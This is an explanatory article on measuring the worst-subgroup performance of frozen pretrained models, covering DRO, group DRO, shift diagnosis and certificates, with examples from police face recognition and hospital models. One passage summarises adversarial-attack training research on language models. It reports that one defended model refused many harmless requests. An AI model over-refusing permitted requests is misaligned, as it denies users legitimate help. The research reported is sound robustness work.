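# Evaluating and certifying the robustness of large pretrained models without retraining them

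## What does it mean to certify a model that cannot be retrained?

Robustness is a model's capacity to keep performing acceptably on cases that differ from those on which its developers trained and tested it. Engineers can pursue it by training the model differently or by measuring how badly a finished model performs under the least favorable conditions that matter to its users. Measurement suits large pretrained models because few of the people who rely on them can change them. A certificate of robustness is a statement, backed by proof or data, that a model's error stays within some limit over a defined range of conditions.

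Average error is a poor guide to such conditions, as a test of British police software shows. Police forces use a face-recognition algorithm made by Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test it. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were absent from a reference database of about 180,000 images, so any match was an error. It reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) that, at a similarity threshold of 0.8, the software produced a false match in 2.7% of these searches and found the right person in 99% of searches for people who were in the database. For Black women the false-match rate was 9.9%, which a buyer might well reject even if the overall rate were acceptable.

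As a customer, the Home Office could not retrain the software. The version in service dated from 2020, although Cognitec had since updated the product several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office could commission a test, and after doing so it bought a different algorithm and commissioned tests of that one too, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the results. The outside laboratory needed only to run the software on photographs of known people and count the errors.

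Many hospitals are in the same position. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that four in five US hospitals used AI in 2025. Among those with predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's risk of deterioration, 74% had models from their electronic health records supplier, 68% had models from other outside developers, and 55% had developed some themselves. A hospital can still run a purchased model on its own patients' records and compare the predictions with what happened. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that in 2024, 65.6% of hospitals with predictive models had checked most or all of them locally for accuracy, and 52.9% had done so for bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an outside evaluation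 in which a sepsis-warning model sold by the records company Epic scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, far below its advertised performance.

A developer who builds on a language model through an API can only control its inputs and see its outputs, but that is enough to test it. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compares the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic cases, each in eight versions that differed in the patient's race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten significant demographic differences in accuracy, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none. The evaluation therefore also pointed to a remedy that required no retraining.

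Cost and a lack of data can also prevent people from retraining a model. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that even fine-tuning a large model can be expensive, and that for rare diseases there may be too little data to train on at all. Someone who cannot improve a model can still decide whether and where to use it, or pick a better one from several.

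### The basic terms

A loss measures how bad one prediction is. In the police test it is 1 when a search for an absent person produces a match and 0 when it does not. Average performance is the mean loss over all cases, here 2.7%. A frozen model, such as the 2020 release of the Cognitec software, is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed during evaluation. Audit data are labeled examples, kept out of training, on which an evaluator runs the frozen model. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) assume that the audit data are independent of the training data. This matters because a model can memorize its training examples and look flawless on them. The photographs of the police test subjects date from 2022, two years after the software's release, so Cognitec cannot have trained that version on them.

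Most models come from empirical risk minimization (ERM), which selects the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. Suppose that 90% of the training data come from a majority group and 10% from a minority. Model A errs on 1% of the majority and 20% of the minority; model B errs on 4% of each. ERM prefers A, whose average error is 2.9%. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prefers B. In the formulation that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) give in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, adapted here to prediction, it seeks

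min over θ of { max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ(X), Y)] },

where θ is the model, ℓ(θ(X), Y) is its loss on an input X with true outcome Y, and E_Q is the average under a data distribution Q. The collection 𝒬 is the uncertainty set: all the distributions against which one wants protection. If 𝒬 contains every possible mix of the two groups, the worst case for A is a population made up entirely of the minority, with 20% error, while B never exceeds 4%.

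Large neural networks complicate this kind of training because they are usually overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example. A network with millions of parameters and ten thousand training X-rays can reproduce all ten thousand labels, including any that are wrong. Li and colleagues observe that worst-case training does not scale to networks that can overfit in this way. They do not change how the model is trained and keep only the inner half of the DRO problem, which is to find how high a given model's average loss can go under any distribution in the set.

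Their uncertainty set consists of subpopulations, which are parts of the population that are defined by chosen attributes and make up at least a stated share α of it. These core attributes, written Z, may be age, race, region or prompt length. Formally, Q qualifies if the population P can be written as a blend, P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a at least α. Black women were 60 of the 401 recruited subjects in the police test, or 15%, so they qualify on their own when α is 10% but not when it is 20%.

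Some such restriction is unavoidable. As Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) remark in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, any imperfect classifier could be accused of being unfair to exactly the people it misclassified. Choosing α means judging whom the guarantee must cover. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or older, which is 5%. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which describes a related diagnostic method, a domain expert likewise sets the minimum subgroup size before the search begins.

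### Failures at an intersection

The familiar alternative is to check a short list of groups, one attribute at a time. Suppose the buyer of the police software tolerates a false-match rate of at most 6% in any group. The National Physical Laboratory's figures at the 0.8 threshold are these:

| False-match rate | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
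| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Every figure in the right-hand column and the bottom row passes, as do all four age bands in the test, the worst of which was ages 21 to 29 at 5.2%. But Black women fail by a wide margin. This failure doesn't show in the figure for Black people because Black men lower it, or in the figure for women because white women lower it.

Kearns and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a population is divided evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier gives a positive label only to Black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender receive the label, but the rate within each of the four combinations is either 0 or 100%. Actual cases are less clear-cut but not rare. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) cites the US employment case *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which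 the discrimination depended on race and gender together. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common algorithms for making classifiers fair often satisfy their constraints on single attributes but violate them on combinations of attributes.

Large pretrained models show the same pattern. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a chest X-ray model that matched or beat radiologists in detecting three conditions. The model's rate of missed disease varied more across demographic groups than the radiologists' did, especially for intersectional groups such as Black women. In one large Boston dataset, the rate at which it wrongly declared patients healthy differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

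Listing every intersection soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups for d protected attributes, so 18 attributes yield 262,144. The main obstacle is computation rather than data. They prove that finding a violated group is as hard as a learning problem known to be intractable in the worst case, although ordinary learning heuristics often work in practice. Li and colleagues avoid listing groups by estimating the conditional risk μ(Z), the model's expected loss among cases that share the same core attributes. From it they estimate the worst-case subpopulation performance W_α, the highest average loss of any subpopulation of size at least α.

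### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) considers a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The drop could have three causes.

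Maryland may have a larger share of the people whom the model already handled badly in West Virginia. This is a shift in proportions, where the same kinds of case appear in a new mix. In the police test, at a looser threshold of 0.7, a search for an absent person had a 0.34 chance of producing a match when the six ethnicity and gender groups were equally common among the people searched for. The chance fell to 0.15 when the laboratory reweighted the same results to the census mix, and to 0.13 with the mix of people arrested. The software and its error rate within each group did not change.

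Alternatively, people with identical demographics may be likelier to have a job in one state than in the other. Here the inputs are the same and the outcomes have changed. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who hardly occur in West Virginia, so that the model meets inputs it has never seen. To separate the three contributions, Cai and colleagues write P for the old distribution, Q for the new one, and S for a distribution concentrated on inputs common in both. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's expected loss at input x under the old and the new outcomes. The rise in average loss is then

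E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The brackets measure, in order, the effects of new proportions, changed outcomes, and rare or unseen inputs. To find S, the method trains a classifier to tell old examples from new ones and gives the most weight to examples the classifier cannot tell apart.

The shared distribution is needed to keep the comparison of outcomes well defined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that when some new inputs lie outside the range of the old data, the usual measure of changed outcomes can take any value, because there are no old outcomes at those inputs to compare with. Their measure pairs each new input mainly with nearby old ones and compares the outcomes of each pair. This measure is well defined, but it depends on what counts as nearby.

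The dominant kind of shift depends on the field. In image recognition, the inputs usually change, because people label a given picture consistently. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that in tabular data, changes in the outcomes for the same inputs are prevalent, because variables that influence the outcome are missing from the table. The difference matters for W_α, which protects only against new proportions. Every subpopulation it covers is part of the audited population, with the outcomes that the audit recorded.

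### Three meanings of "certificate"

In research on adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to cause an error, a certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a set distance of an input will change the model's answer. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) define a classifier F as locally robust at an input x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. A sound certifier approves x only if this holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that region. The proof does not establish that the answer is correct.

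Such proofs require a lot of computation. A certifier that always settles the question must solve an NP-complete problem, for which no efficient general method is known. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods for already trained networks could need up to five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network. Methods that need less computation add random noise to the input and sample the answers, so their guarantees hold with high probability, usually at least 99.9%, rather than with certainty. Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification is useful mainly when engineers build it into training. This is a serious objection to proofs about regions of input, and it rules them out for most users of a frozen model. It does not apply to claims about average loss over groups of people, which require no proof about individual inputs.

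For those claims, the relevant certificate is a statistical bound that holds at a stated confidence level. In the police test, the false-match rate for Black people was 5.5% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a rough one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.5 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 8%. In the loosest usage, a certificate is a point estimate that passes a threshold. The 5.5% estimate would meet the 6% ceiling in that sense, even though the upper bound exceeds it.

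Evaluation on data can supply the bound and the estimate but not the proof, because a finite number of tested inputs leaves the rest of any region unexamined. Li and colleagues use "certificate" for the threshold α*, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. A smaller α* means that the guarantee covers smaller groups. The true α* is a property of the population, and the number a hospital computes from its audit data is a point estimate. Li and colleagues also derive upper confidence bounds on the worst-case loss, W_α, which support a stronger claim. If the bound at a size chosen in advance, say 5%, is below the acceptable loss, then α* is at most 5% with the same confidence.

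## Why is it hard to train very large networks to be robust?

A developer who can retrain a model may try to lower its worst-case loss directly, by solving the whole min-max problem of DRO and not just its inner half. How hard this is depends largely on which distributions the uncertainty set 𝒬 contains. In group DRO, the developer names m groups in advance, and 𝒬 contains every mixture q₁P₁ + … + q_mP_m. Here P_g is the distribution of cases in group g, and the weights q_g are nonnegative and sum to 1. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight falls on the group with the highest loss. The problem therefore simplifies to

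min over θ of { max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ(X), Y)] }.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) presents a widely used algorithm for this. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After computing the loss on an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. It then changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high loss therefore gain influence over the parameters during training. For the same number of passes through the data, the algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

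### No training loss left to redistribute

Group DRO matters when lowering one group's loss means raising another's, as in the earlier choice between model A, which served the majority better, and model B, which served both groups equally. A network with enough parameters to fit every training example avoids this trade-off on its training data. Its loss is close to zero in every group, so any weighted average of the group losses is also close to zero. The same solutions are then optimal under both ERM and group DRO, even though they can behave very differently on new cases.

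Sagawa and colleagues showed the effect on three datasets, using the image classifier ResNet50 and the early language model BERT. They built each dataset's groups around a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from land birds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model has to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples have such a word in a sentence that follows from the other.

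ERM reached average test accuracies of 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5% on the three datasets. Accuracy on the worst group was much lower, and depended heavily on how the training was done:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, trained to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
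| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| ERM, best settings found | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups, best settings found | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO, best settings found | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

When training ran to convergence, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. Both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, so the errors appeared almost entirely on new data. Waterbirds was an exception, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points with no extra regularization, although both models fitted the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues pass over this result when they describe the two methods as performing similarly. A perfect fit evidently weakens group DRO but doesn't always eliminate its benefit.

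The remedy was to stop the model from fitting all of its training data, either by early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data, or by putting a strong penalty on the size of the parameters. With either method, the model again has to trade training accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, because it sacrificed accuracy on the minority for average accuracy. Group DRO classified 97.5% of them correctly, and its worst-group test accuracy was 84.6%, against 21.3% for ERM. For BERT, the larger penalty did not help and only early stopping worked. Early-stopped group DRO had lower average accuracy than ERM trained to convergence, by about 4 points on Waterbirds, 3 on CelebA and 1 on MultiNLI.

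The early-stopping rows make group DRO's advantage look somewhat larger than it is, because early stopping made ERM much worse on the two image datasets. The last three rows are a fairer comparison because each method uses its best settings. In those rows, simply sampling equally from all groups achieves most of the gain on the image datasets but does slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

Small groups remain a problem even with regularization, because a model overfits them more. When group DRO was trained on Waterbirds with a strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy on the smallest group and 1.0 point below on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. The added term is larger for smaller groups, so training gives them more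 weight than their loss alone would. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Why different weights can lead to the same model

A theorem explains why reweighting has so little effect on a model that fits its training data. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) consider every training method that gives each example i a weight qᵢ(t) at step t and reduces the weighted average of the losses. This class includes ERM, which weights all examples equally; importance weighting, which fixes the weights so that every group counts equally; and group DRO, which changes the weights during training.

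The proof is short for a linear model, which predicts ⟨θ, x⟩, the sum of the inputs multiplied by the parameters. Suppose that there are more parameters than training examples, and that the loss is half the squared error. With learning rate η, one step of training is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σᵢ qᵢ(t) (⟨θ(t), xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each step adds multiples of the training inputs xᵢ to the parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. After any number of steps, θ(t) − θ(0) therefore lies in the span of the inputs (the set of their linear combinations). If the n inputs are linearly independent, this span has n dimensions, and exactly one point reachable from θ(0) satisfies the n equations ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ. Any method in the class that drives the training loss to zero must converge to that point.

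For example, suppose the two training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with outcomes 1 and 2, and all parameters start at zero. Every parameter vector of the form (1, 2, c) fits both examples. Training never changes the third parameter, because both inputs are zero in that position, so it ends at (1, 2, 0). Giving the second example more weight only makes the second parameter reach 2 sooner. For a new input (0, 0, 1), the trained model predicts 0 however the examples are weighted.

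Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. They trained the model separately with ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. In each case the training loss went to zero, and the three sets of parameters converged to the same point.

The argument extends to very wide neural networks because they stay close to a linear model throughout training. This linear model takes as inputs the gradients of the network's output with respect to its initial parameters. The predictions of a reweighted model and an ERM model, both of width w, eventually differ by at most order w^(−1/4), which vanishes as w grows. Penalizing movement away from the initial parameters changes little unless it also keeps the network from fitting the training data. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions of an extremely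 wide network differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order √ε. On the six images, all three methods still ended at the same point with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 separated them, but the training loss no longer reached zero. This matches an earlier finding by Sagawa and colleagues with much larger models.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the network is fully connected and extremely wide, the learning rate is small, training continues forever, and the weights on the training examples converge to positive values. The result for wide networks also assumes the squared loss. With the logistic loss, which is common in classification, the parameters grow without limit, and Zhai and colleagues prove an analogous result only for linear models, whose parameters converge in direction to the largest-margin classifier whatever the weights. For wide networks with this loss, they need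 a penalty to keep the parameters finite. The gain on Waterbirds does not contradict the theorem, because ResNet50 is a convolutional network and was trained for a finite time.

A more serious objection is that networks this close to linear hardly change their internal features during training, whereas practical networks do. Zhai and colleagues concede this but note that in earlier comparisons on real applications, reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping. The theorem is best read as an explanation of that pattern, not as proof that reweighting must fail in every large network.

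More data or better pretraining could work better than reweighting the training examples, because the final model depends on the training inputs and the starting parameters. Changing the loss to require a wider margin on examples from small groups could also help. For someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model, the choice of model may therefore matter more than how they weight the examples.

### Is the number of parameters itself the obstacle?

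Some forms of robust training require a lot of computation for reasons that have little to do with the size of the network. One method for training against worst-case subpopulations solves a convex program with n² variables at every gradient step, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the program has 100 million variables, however small the model is.

Other formulations avoid this cost. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study training that minimizes the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the loss, the average over the worst α-fraction of examples. In terms of weights, the loss to be minimized is

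max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ, with Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αN),

where N is the number of training examples and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, no example can have a weight above 1/50, so the maximum spreads the weight evenly over the 50 examples with the highest loss.

Finding those 50 seems to require computing all 1,000 losses at every step. A small random batch gives a biased estimate, because the worst 5% of a batch is on average less bad than the worst 5% of the whole dataset. Levy and colleagues prove that for batches of n examples this bias is at most of order 1/√(αn), relative to the largest possible loss, so a large enough batch keeps the bias within any chosen limit.

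They then count how many gradients an algorithm must compute to come within ε of the best achievable value. Ordinary training needs on the order of 1/ε² gradients, and a method that reads the full dataset at each step needs N/ε². Their best algorithm for CVaR needs 1/(αε²), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. At α = 5%, this is about 20 times as many as ordinary training, and the factor does not depend on the number of examples or parameters. In experiments, their methods needed between 9 and 36 times fewer gradients than full-dataset methods, and the bias became negligible with batches as small as ten examples.

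The guarantee holds for convex losses, which have no separate local minima where training can get stuck, so the experiments trained linear models, the largest on the image collection ImageNet. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so the proof does not cover them. Each gradient also takes more computation in a larger model, but the increase is the same in ordinary training. Together with the overhead of under 5% that Sagawa and colleagues measured on deep networks, this suggests that the number of parameters does not in itself make reweighting hard.

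In adversarial training, by contrast, the uncertainty set includes altered inputs that are absent from the training data. The developer has to find these inputs by attacking the current model, and repeat the attack as the model changes. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for language models they had fine-tuned as classifiers, for instance to detect spam. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion.

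In each round, the researchers ran a search for a string of ten tokens (words or fragments of words) that would flip the model's answer when appended to the text. They attacked 200 new examples this way, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total.

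*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyzes the public data from these runs to estimate how much computation the defense takes. For eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale adds up all the computation, including the search for attacks, until the attack succeeds on at most 10% of spam examples. Accuracy before the attack must also stay within two points of its starting value. The total grows as N^0.60, where N is now the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. On this curve, a model 340 times as large takes about 33 times as much computation to protect. Pretraining computation grows in proportion to N in this family, since every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The defense therefore falls from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to about 0.03% for the largest.

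These figures suggest that adversarial training does not become unaffordable as models grow, at least for a developer who could pay for the pretraining. But the exponent is uncertain. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest five, and they strengthened the training attacks more slowly for small models. Canale thinks this plausibly inflated the cost for small models, making the growth look slower than it is. For the four smallest models, which shared one recipe, the estimated exponent is 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

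Adversarial training also protects against only a narrow range of attacks. After training against strings at the end of a text, no Pythia model reliably resisted strings at the beginning, although the larger ones coped fairly well with strings inserted nine-tenths of the way through. After training against random strings instead, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger attack. Howe and colleagues also found that, for a given model, an attacker could offset a doubling of training computation by less than doubling the attack computation. The range of attacks a developer would have to train against is a greater difficulty than the cost of each round of training.

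### Groups have to be known in advance

Reweighting avoids the search for new inputs, but group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues could supply these labels because they knew which cue would mislead the model: background, gender or negation. A developer who does not suspect that backgrounds matter has no reason to label waterbirds on land as a separate group. The model does not need the labels once it is in use, but the researchers also used group labels in the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training, based on worst-group accuracy.

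Defining more groups does not solve the problem, because it leaves too few examples per group. The 18 yes-or-no attributes mentioned earlier yield 262,144 intersections, more than the number of training examples in MultiNLI. Most of those groups would be empty or nearly so, and group DRO overfits small groups even when there are only four groups. However, in supplementary experiments, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO could keep worst-group accuracy high when the groups were imperfectly specified.

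A developer can do without group labels by minimizing CVaR, or by guarding against every distribution within some distance of the training data, but the uncertainty set then includes implausible populations. The 5% of examples with the highest loss may include mislabeled photographs and unanswerable questions, which no real change in the population would bring together. A model that concentrates on them may lose accuracy on other examples without any benefit. Named groups prevent this by limiting the worst case to populations that someone has reason to expect.

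### Group DRO in language-model post-training

Work published in 2026 applies group DRO to language models of up to 9 billion parameters during post-training, the stage after pretraining. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning on model answers, preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program or another model scores. The data come from many sources, such as mathematics, code and general instructions, and these sources can serve as ready-made groups.

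Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, change only the order in which a model trains on its data. Ordinary training draws from all sources at a fixed rate. Their sampler keeps a running average of each source's loss, weighted toward recent values, and adds a bonus that grows while a source goes unsampled. It draws the next batch from the source with the highest total. The bonus is necessary because a source's loss is measured only when the model trains on that source, and older values go out of date as the model changes. The worst source changed often, on average 20 to 41 times per 1,000 steps, depending on the type of training.

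| Accuracy in % | Worst source, fixed rate | Worst source, adaptive | Average, fixed rate | Average, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
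| Reinforcement learning, GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

With the adaptive sampler, accuracy on the worst source rose in all six settings, by 1.4 to 7.0 points, while average accuracy fell in three of them. The sampler added almost no computing time. In preference optimization with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a training step took 21.94 seconds with it and 21.90 seconds without it, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. A competing method did slightly better on that model, with 80.3% on the worst source, but it first has to train a specialist model for each source.

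These gains are compatible with the theorem of Zhai and colleagues. In post-training, a model typically sees most examples no more than once, so it does not come close to fitting them all and its losses do not vanish. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers at each step, so there is no fixed set to memorize. The problem that made group DRO fail on CelebA depends on long training over a fixed dataset, which much of current post-training does not involve.

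*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, by Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), also removes the need for labels. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 mathematics problems, and sorted the problems into groups by how often the model had recently solved them. A problem moves to another group as the model improves. One version of the method gives the groups with the highest loss more influence over the parameters. Its objective replaces the maximum over the B group losses L_b with a smooth approximation,

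(1/η) log Σ_b exp(η L_b),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most (log B)/η. With ten groups and η = 10 the excess is at most 0.23. Because the approximation is smooth, every group keeps some influence, and noise in one group's estimated loss does less damage.

A second version changes how many answers the model attempts per problem and leaves the groups' influence unchanged. Problems that the model nearly always solves yield little information, so the method moves attempts from these to harder problems, keeping the average at four per problem. According to the underlying theory, the number of attempts should be proportional to the square root of the variance in a group's training signal, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many.

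Both versions raised the share of benchmark problems that a model solved at least once in eight tries. The reweighting version raised it from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. Panaganti and colleagues describe the comparison as compute-neutral. But these are overall scores, taken at the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't measure improvement in the worst group. The evidence for that improvement comes from a smaller study on a single benchmark, where reweighting by difficulty raised the worst group's first-try accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%. Group DRO with fixed categories of problem reached 37.7%.

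Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) combine the same idea with adversarial training in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. They start from methods that alter the numerical representation of a prompt, which takes less computation than searching through possible strings of text. Those methods average the loss over all attacked prompts. Zhang and colleagues instead use a soft maximum much like the one above, which gives more weight to the attacks that work best. They either recompute its sharpness at each step or let the model learn it.

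With one of the underlying methods, recomputing the sharpness lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%, with little loss of usefulness. On Zephyr-7B it lowered the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the score on a set of 40 harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. A model can resist attacks by refusing too many requests, and a worst-case loss computed only on attacks does not penalize this. When the emphasis on the worst cases was increased past a moderate level, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded more often again. The attack tests used only 40 harmful requests, so small differences between methods mean little.

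Worst-case training can thus work on large pretrained models, at least for groups that a developer can name or construct. For these groups, it adds little overhead and brings modest gains at the sizes tested so far. It is not yet known whether the gains persist in larger models, or with dozens of sources instead of the two to four that Zang and colleagues used in their main comparisons. Their theoretical guarantees do not help much here, because they prove them for convex losses, and the losses of language models are not convex.

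The choice of groups limits these results more than model size does. A sampler that balances code against mathematics may not fix a failure that affects older women in both, and groups based on difficulty may not match any population that a hospital or police force would recognize. All of these methods also require access to the model's parameters and training process, which customers usually lack. Finding out how well robust training worked still requires a separate evaluation, and the worst-source accuracies in the table come from running the finished models on test data.

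## How is the worst subgroup of a given size found?

To find the worst subgroup, an evaluator runs the frozen model on the audit data and records each case's loss and core attributes. Li and colleagues use these records to estimate W_α, the highest average loss in any subpopulation of size at least α. They presented the method at NeurIPS in 2021 and later published a revised version in Mathematics of Operations Research.

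A small example with known error rates shows what W_α measures. Suppose a company buys a model that sorts customers' messages by topic. The loss is 1 when the model picks the wrong topic and 0 otherwise, and the core attributes Z are the language and length of the message:

| Messages | Share of all messages | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 50% | 0.05 |
| Long, English | 30% | 0.10 |
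| Short, other languages | 15% | 0.20 |
| Long, other languages | 5% | 0.50 |

Each error rate is a value of the conditional risk, μ(Z) = E[ℓ(θ(X), Y) | Z]. The average error over all messages is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.11.

### The average of the worst cases

Let 𝒬_α be the set of all subpopulations Q of size at least α, so that P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ with a at least α. Then

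W_α = sup over Q in 𝒬_α of E_Q[μ(Z)].

The supremum (sup) is the least upper bound, which in this example is simply the maximum.

Because the blend condition makes αQ a part of P, no kind of message can be more than 1/α times as common in Q as in P. At α = 20%, each group's share can grow at most fivefold, so long non-English messages can go from 5% to 25%. The worst mix is 25% long non-English messages, which have the highest error rate, and 75% short non-English messages, which have the next highest. This gives W_0.2 = 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.275. The subpopulation consists of all the non-English messages, which are 20% of the total.

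At α = 10%, the share of long non-English messages can grow tenfold to 50%. Short non-English messages fill the other half, so W_0.1 = 0.35. Only a third of the short non-English messages are included, and this third must be random because nothing in Z distinguishes them from one another. At α = 5%, only the long non-English messages remain, and W_0.05 = 0.50.

For any share α of the population, the worst subgroup is found by ranking cases by conditional risk and taking them from the highest down until they make up that share. Their average risk is the CVaR of μ(Z), the measure that Levy and colleagues applied to individual losses. Notation varies between works. In *Hidden Tails* (2026), for example, CVaR at level 0.95 means the average of the worst 5%.

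W_α also limits how much the average error can rise when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the company expands abroad, and the four groups now make up 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of its messages. No group's share has grown more than fourfold, so if the error rate within each group stays the same, the average error cannot exceed W_0.25, which is 0.24, and it is actually 0.20.

### A search over one number

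With many attributes, searching through all possible distributions Q would be impractical. Li and colleagues replace that search with an equivalent problem, the dual, which has a single unknown number η:

W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊] }.

The symbol (·)₊ means that negative values count as zero, so the expectation is the average amount by which the conditional risk exceeds η.

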